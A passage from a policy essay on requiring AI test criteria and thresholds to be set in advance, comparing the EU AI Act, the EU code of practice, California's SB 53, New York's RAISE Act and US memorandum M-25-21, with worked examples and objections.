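Even the changes in the plan need testing, and the agent gets only about 1,500 requests a week, too few to test weekly updates on live customers. By the rule of three, a week without a wrongful payment shows only that the rate is below 2 in 1,000, which is twice the ceiling. The shop would have to run each version on several thousand stored requests whose correct outcomes it knows. Stored requests do not include the latest scams, so it would also need a limited live trial.

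Frequent updates also give bad versions more chances to pass by luck, just as extra measures give a useless agent more chances to look beneficial. The shop would do better to combine its changes and test them once a month.

The shop might use another AI model to grade the stored requests, but the FDA offers little help in deciding whether that grader is good enough. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no validation thresholds for AI graders.

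#### Updates from the supplier

A device manufacturer can hold back an update that fails testing, but the shop rents its model, and the supplier may replace it without asking. A rule against releasing failed updates doesn't help if the update has already arrived. The shop therefore needs a contract that keeps the old version available until testing is complete, or a plan to send all requests to staff in the meantime. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for AI in hospitals, includes a log of every change and a way to return to an earlier version, both of which would be useful to the shop.

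General-purpose agents are the hardest case because employees can give them any task, so nobody can list the tasks beforehand or say what a correct result would be. The company could instead register the agent's powers: how much it may spend, which files it may delete, and whom it may contact without approval. These powers change less often than the tasks, and the company can count how often the agent misuses them. The company could file a separate registration for any task important enough to need its own measure of benefit.

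## Laws that require AI test criteria to be set or published in advance

The FDA's change plans apply only to medical devices, but several broader rules on AI require some organisations to specify test criteria, safety thresholds or expected benefits in advance. Nearly all of these rules let the organisation choose its own pass mark. Of the six rules in the table, only the US government's rules for its own agencies require a statement of expected benefit.

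| Rule | What the organisation must settle in advance | Who chooses the level | Who can read it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9(8) | Measures and thresholds for testing high-risk systems | The provider | Authorities | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 60 | A plan for testing a high-risk system in real conditions | The provider, with an authority's approval | Authorities, unless the provider agrees to publish | Applies since August 2026 |
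| EU code of practice | Risk tiers and a safety margin | The developer | The EU's AI Office in full, the public at most in summary | Commission enforcement possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Thresholds for catastrophic risk | The developer | Everyone, apart from redactions | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework similar to California's | The developer | Everyone, apart from redactions | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
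| US memorandum M-25-21 | Expected benefit, and testing before use | The agency | Mainly the agency and the White House budget office | Agencies had until April 2026 to comply |

### Thresholds before testing: Article 9(8)

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Most of these duties apply to the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

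Under Article 9(8), the provider must test a high-risk system before putting it on the market, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose (current wording in the European Commission's *Article 9*). For example, a provider of recruitment software might decide before testing that the system may wrongly reject at most 2% of qualified applicants, and that the test must show this with 95% confidence. Of the six rules, Article 9(8) comes closest to requiring a preregistered test.

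However, Article 9(8) does not require the provider to deposit its thresholds with anyone before the test or to prove when it wrote them. A provider could therefore fit its thresholds to the results of a private test, and an authority that inspected the documents later might be unable to tell.

Article 9(5) requires that the risk remaining after precautions "is judged to be acceptable", but it gives no figure and does not specify who decides. Providers assess their own compliance for most of the high-risk uses on the Act's list, so the company that wants to sell the system is the first to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

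The choice of measure matters as much as the level of the threshold. Suppose the recruitment software wrongly rejects 0.5% of qualified applicants in a group that makes up nine tenths of the total, and 5.5% of those in the remaining tenth. The overall rate is 1%, so the software passes a 2% threshold even though it wrongly rejects one group at eleven times the rate of the other. A provider that registered a separate limit for each group would have to fix the problem.

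Article 9 would probably not apply to the refund shop, since handling refunds is not on the list of high-risk uses. A company that buys an agent to shortlist job applicants would benefit from the provider's tests, but those tests check whether the system works as intended and is safe enough. Article 9 does not require the buyer to state how much time or money the agent should save.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery and toys.

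### Approval and registration of real-world tests: Article 60

A provider that wants to try a high-risk system on real people before selling it faces stricter rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 60*, an annotated copy of the provision, sets out the procedure:

1. The provider writes a plan covering the test's aims, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring, and submits it to the national authority that supervises the market.
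2. The authority approves or rejects the plan. If it has not answered within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.
3. The provider registers the test in an EU database, where it receives a unique number.
4. Participants give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. The police can test without consent if asking for it would defeat the purpose, but the test must not harm the people involved.
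5. The test lasts up to six months. The provider can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why.
6. After a serious incident, the provider must reduce the danger immediately, or suspend or end the test.
7. The provider tells the authority the final outcome.

This resembles a registered report more than an ordinary filed plan, because an outsider can object before the test begins. The authority can also inspect the test without warning. But a plan is approved if the authority doesn't respond, so a test can begin without anybody having read its plan, which would not happen at a journal.

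The Act's definition of a test plan does not mention a success threshold, though the Commission is supposed to specify the plan's contents in more detail and could add one. Without one, a provider could obtain approval for a well-run test and decide afterwards what counted as a good result. Article 60's rule on extensions has a similar weakness, since the refund shop could get a second month after a bad first one by sending an explanation.

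These rules start on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. Providers can therefore already run approved tests more than a year before they must meet the standards that the tests are meant to check. Testing in real conditions is optional, and Article 60 covers only tests before a system goes on sale or into service. A new *Article 60a* lets EU countries allow similar tests for another group of regulated products.

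The public sees almost none of this, so a researcher who wanted to repeat COMPare's work on AI tests would have neither the plans nor the results. According to the European Commission's *Article 71*, only the authorities and the Commission can read the registrations of real-world tests, unless the provider consents to publication. The registrations also contain little detail. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the required fields includes a summary of the plan and a note if the test stops early, but the final outcome goes to the national authority.

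The same database will hold public entries for high-risk systems on the market, but Article 9 does not require providers to publish their thresholds there. The European Commission's online *High-Risk AI Systems Database* is headed "POC", presumably for "proof of concept".

### Risk tiers and safety margins in the EU's code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. Developers of the most advanced ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. They can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or by other means. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter say they assumed that these duties would apply to only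 about 5 to 15 companies.

A developer that signs the code must define measurable tiers of risk for each danger, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie above the model's present level. The developer must also explain why staying within its criteria keeps the risk acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must reduce it before proceeding, and may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

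The code also requires a safety margin that allows for three kinds of uncertainty: the model may improve after the test, the test may have missed some of the model's ability, and the safeguards may fail. For example, suppose a developer sets a tier at solving 50% of a set of expert biology tasks, and its new model solves 35%. Better prompts found after earlier tests raised scores by as much as 8 points, and the developer expects a gain of 5 points before the next test. It should therefore treat the model as if it scored 48%, just below the tier. A model that scored 38% would count as having reached the tier.

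Safeguards need a similar allowance. If a filter blocked 95% of dangerous requests in testing, the developer might plan for it to block only 90% in use, which doubles the number expected to get through.

The code gives no such figures and requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so a developer could assume that its tests miss 1 point of ability instead of 8. The code would not necessarily have prevented Anthropic from setting a precise margin that it could not reliably measure, as it did with its sixfold buffer. The code also allows purely qualitative estimates of risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares company policies with the code, describes the limit in Anthropic's policy at the time as a "qualitative boundary".

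#### What the AI Office receives

The code has much stronger requirements for records. The developer must finalise its safety framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, and give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, an unredacted copy within five business days. Any update needs a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. The developer must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, which gives the AI Office a dated prediction to check against what happens.

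At least once a year after releasing a model, the developer must review how well it has followed its own framework and disclose each failure, with the reason. Anthropic's October 2024 list of such failures was voluntary, and OpenAI did not mention in its statements about Astra that it expected to update its framework first.

For each model, the developer also sends the AI Office a report that justifies the decision to release the model, details the safety margin and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification "would no longer hold". For the refund shop, one such condition might be a new scam. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on sale, but a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

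Outsiders get less, because the developer has to publish only summaries of its framework and reports, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. It can also remove sensitive commercial information. The code gives more protection to independent researchers who test a released model under the code's access rules. A developer normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, whereas Anthropic could have vetoed one of the reviews of its risk report.

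The AI Office therefore has most of the material it would need to compare plan and outcome. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission could begin enforcement on 2 August 2026 by demanding information, getting access to models or ordering recalls. The Commission has also consulted on detailed enforcement rules, and LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* reports that the draft covers access to source code and model weights, and independence standards for outside experts.

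Reading the reports requires staff. When the code came out, the leaders of the drafting group supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and warned that nobody there had the job of following frontier AI developments. COMPare's volunteers needed up to seven hours for one medical article, and a report on an advanced AI model is far longer.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

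California requires more public disclosure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies mainly to companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

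By the time it releases a new model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. The law firm note *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) contrasts this public disclosure with the EU's rules, under which developers report to the regulator.

The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law does not forbid weakening a threshold, so a company could loosen a limit, release a model under the new limit the next day, and explain the change weeks later.

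Even so, a duty to justify changes would have filled some gaps in the companies' own records. Williams and Freund found no explanation in Anthropic's version 3.0 for removing nuclear and radiological risks. This does not mean Anthropic broke the law, because the duty applies to the document a company publishes as its legal framework, and Anthropic had published a separate one for California in December 2025.

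A company that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies to false statements about compliance, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so the bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt more than the fine.

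The Attorney General would first have to prove a violation, and how hard that is depends on how the company wrote its framework. If the company promised not to release a model that solves more than half of a named set of tasks, a court could check whether it kept that promise. It would be much harder for a court to decide whether OpenAI had violated its 2025 framework, which allows release once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* also notes that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

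The law therefore makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. It partly offsets this by protecting employees who report violations, since they may know what the company originally meant by a vague phrase. An earlier version of the bill also required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

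From 1 January 2027, California must produce yearly reports on safety incidents and on employees' warnings. The reports will use anonymised, aggregated data, so readers will not be able to tell from them which company departed from its framework.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. Under the version agreed when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, large developers must publish their safety frameworks, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents. The act also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. A permanent office is more likely than a busy Attorney General to read each framework and compare it with what the company did, but New York, like California, lets companies choose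 their own thresholds.

### Expected benefits in US government agencies

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which governs how federal agencies use AI. It is the only one of the six rules that requires the user's expected benefit to be written down and checked.

The strictest requirements cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and plan how to reduce the risks. It must also write an impact assessment that states the system's purpose and expected benefit, and support the benefit with figures, or with qualitative analysis if figures aren't suitable. Typical measures are cost savings and shorter waiting times. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review the assessment,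 and an official must accept the remaining risk.

A benefits office that wanted an agent to process claims might forecast that the average wait will fall from 30 days to 20. That forecast sets no threshold for success. If the wait falls only to 28 days, the memorandum does not say that the agent has failed. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the required practices, but it can follow all of them and still get a disappointing result. The agency could set a threshold by adding a sentence to the assessment, such as "We will end the contract if the wait is still above 25 days after six months."

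Agencies had a year to put these practices in place, and senior AI officials can grant waivers. The agency chooses the measure, runs the test and reviews the result, which is the same weakness found in a company's own safety policy. Although an agency has no product to sell, officials who bought an expensive system may be just as reluctant as a company to call it a failure.

### How precise the companies' frameworks are

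Both the EU's code and California's law rely on frameworks that companies write themselves, so their value depends on how much the frameworks commit a company to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper by researchers at SaferAI, graded twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest overall (Anthropic) | 34% |
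| Median overall | 18% |
| Lowest overall (Cohere) | 8% |
| A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve | 54% |
| Median for analysing and evaluating risk | 17% |
| Every company's score for defining how much risk it will tolerate | Below 25% |

The low scores for risk tolerance matter most here. Companies often defined their thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and gave no measurable condition, even a qualitative one. Outsiders would struggle to predict what a company will do or to check later whether it kept its commitments. The study also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification.

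These percentages depend on a demanding standard. Aviation has had decades to develop its methods, and the graders acknowledge that scoring involves judgment. They assessed what companies wrote, so a company that is careful but doesn't describe its practices in detail would score badly. The 54% figure is harder to dismiss, because it requires only what at least one competitor had already put in writing.

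The study dates from 2025, before California's law took effect and before the Commission could enforce the EU's rules. If someone repeats it in 2027 with the same criteria, the change in scores for risk tolerance would be a good indication of whether the laws have made companies more precise. Fear of fines may instead have made them vaguer.

### Objections to a legal duty

#### Companies would set easy thresholds

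If missing a threshold has consequences, it makes sense to set a low one, and a private pilot makes this easy. Suppose an agent saved 12% of staff time in a pilot, with a standard error of 2 percentage points, and the registered trial will be equally precise. The two results will typically differ by about 2.8 points, so a manager who registers a threshold of 7% has about a 96% chance of passing. If the agent must save 15% to cover its cost, the company will probably lose money on an agent it has announced as a success.

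A law can require people to explain where a target comes from, though it can't make them register ambitious ones. The manager would have to state the break-even point and the pilot's result next to the 7%, and anyone reading the plan would see the problem. The EU's code already requires developers to justify their risk criteria. Someone can still conceal a pilot, but making a false statement in a legal filing is riskier than leaving something out of a press release.

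The law should also treat benefits and harms differently. A company that misses a benefit target has mostly hurt itself, so the authority should punish it for hiding the result, not for missing the target. Companies would then have much less reason to set low targets. A lax limit on harm to other people is dangerous however openly the company explains it, so someone other than the company should set that limit, as Levy and Perl propose.

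#### Plans contain secrets

A registered safety plan might reveal unreleased products to competitors and show attackers what a company does not test for. California therefore lets companies redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security. Companies must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe and justify what they removed.

Confidential registration is the best answer to this objection, but only if the secrecy is partial and temporary. The authority would hold the full plan, while a public register would show who filed it and when. After the trial, the company would publish whether it had met each criterion. The full plan would become public after, say, two years, except for details that would help someone cause harm. Article 60 sets no time limit on the confidentiality of its registrations, so outsiders may never find out how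 a test ended.

Thresholds also need less secrecy than the tests themselves. Publishing the questions in a biological weapons test may be dangerous, but publishing a commitment to add safeguards if the model answers more than half of them gives an attacker little help.

If only the authority can read the plans, it has to do all the checking, and the FDA's record with missing trial results shows that an authority may hardly use its legal powers. Outsiders found most of the problems in the earlier cases, so the public part of a registration should contain at least enough for them to notice that a result is overdue.

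#### Small firms could not afford it

Existing laws mostly exempt small firms or ask less of them. California's safety framework requirement starts at $500 million in revenue, a threshold legislators raised from $100 million, and the EU's code lets smaller companies submit less detailed reports. The paperwork need not cost much either, since METR (2025) has published a free safety framework template, based mainly on the EU's code, that anyone may copy.

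Running the trial is a bigger obstacle. By the rule of three, a deployer needs 3,000 cases without an error to show that an agent errs less than once in 1,000. The refund shop handles that many in two weeks, but a shop with 300 refunds a month would need ten months. A law that set the same error limit and standard of proof for both would in effect limit AI agents to large companies.

Small shops that use the same agent could pool their results. Ten shops that each handle 300 refunds a month would together have 3,000, and the agent's supplier could organise the trial and register it once for all of them. The shops would need similar returns policies, and each would still need its own stopping rule. A law could also exempt agents that can do little damage, such as one that can refund at most €20 and passes everything else to a person.

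#### Numbers would give false confidence

Nobody can measure the yearly chance that an AI model will help cause a catastrophe. If a law required a figure, companies would supply one, and officials might trust it more than they should. This objection is strongest for the rarest and worst harms, because no feasible test could confirm the figure, as Kaur's calculations show.

But a decision rule can be exact even when the risk estimate is not. A developer could register that if its model solves 10 of 20 specified tasks, an outside team will review it before release. Two strangers would agree on whether the review was due, even though the rule makes no claim about the probability of disaster. The code allows for such rules because it combines measurable tiers with qualitative risk estimates.

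A company that releases a model accepts some level of risk, even if it describes that level vaguely or never writes it down. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that defining an unacceptable level "forces people to decide how much risk they will accept". If the plan is public, people can at least criticize a poorly chosen number before the release, and the company can replace it with a better one if it explains the change.
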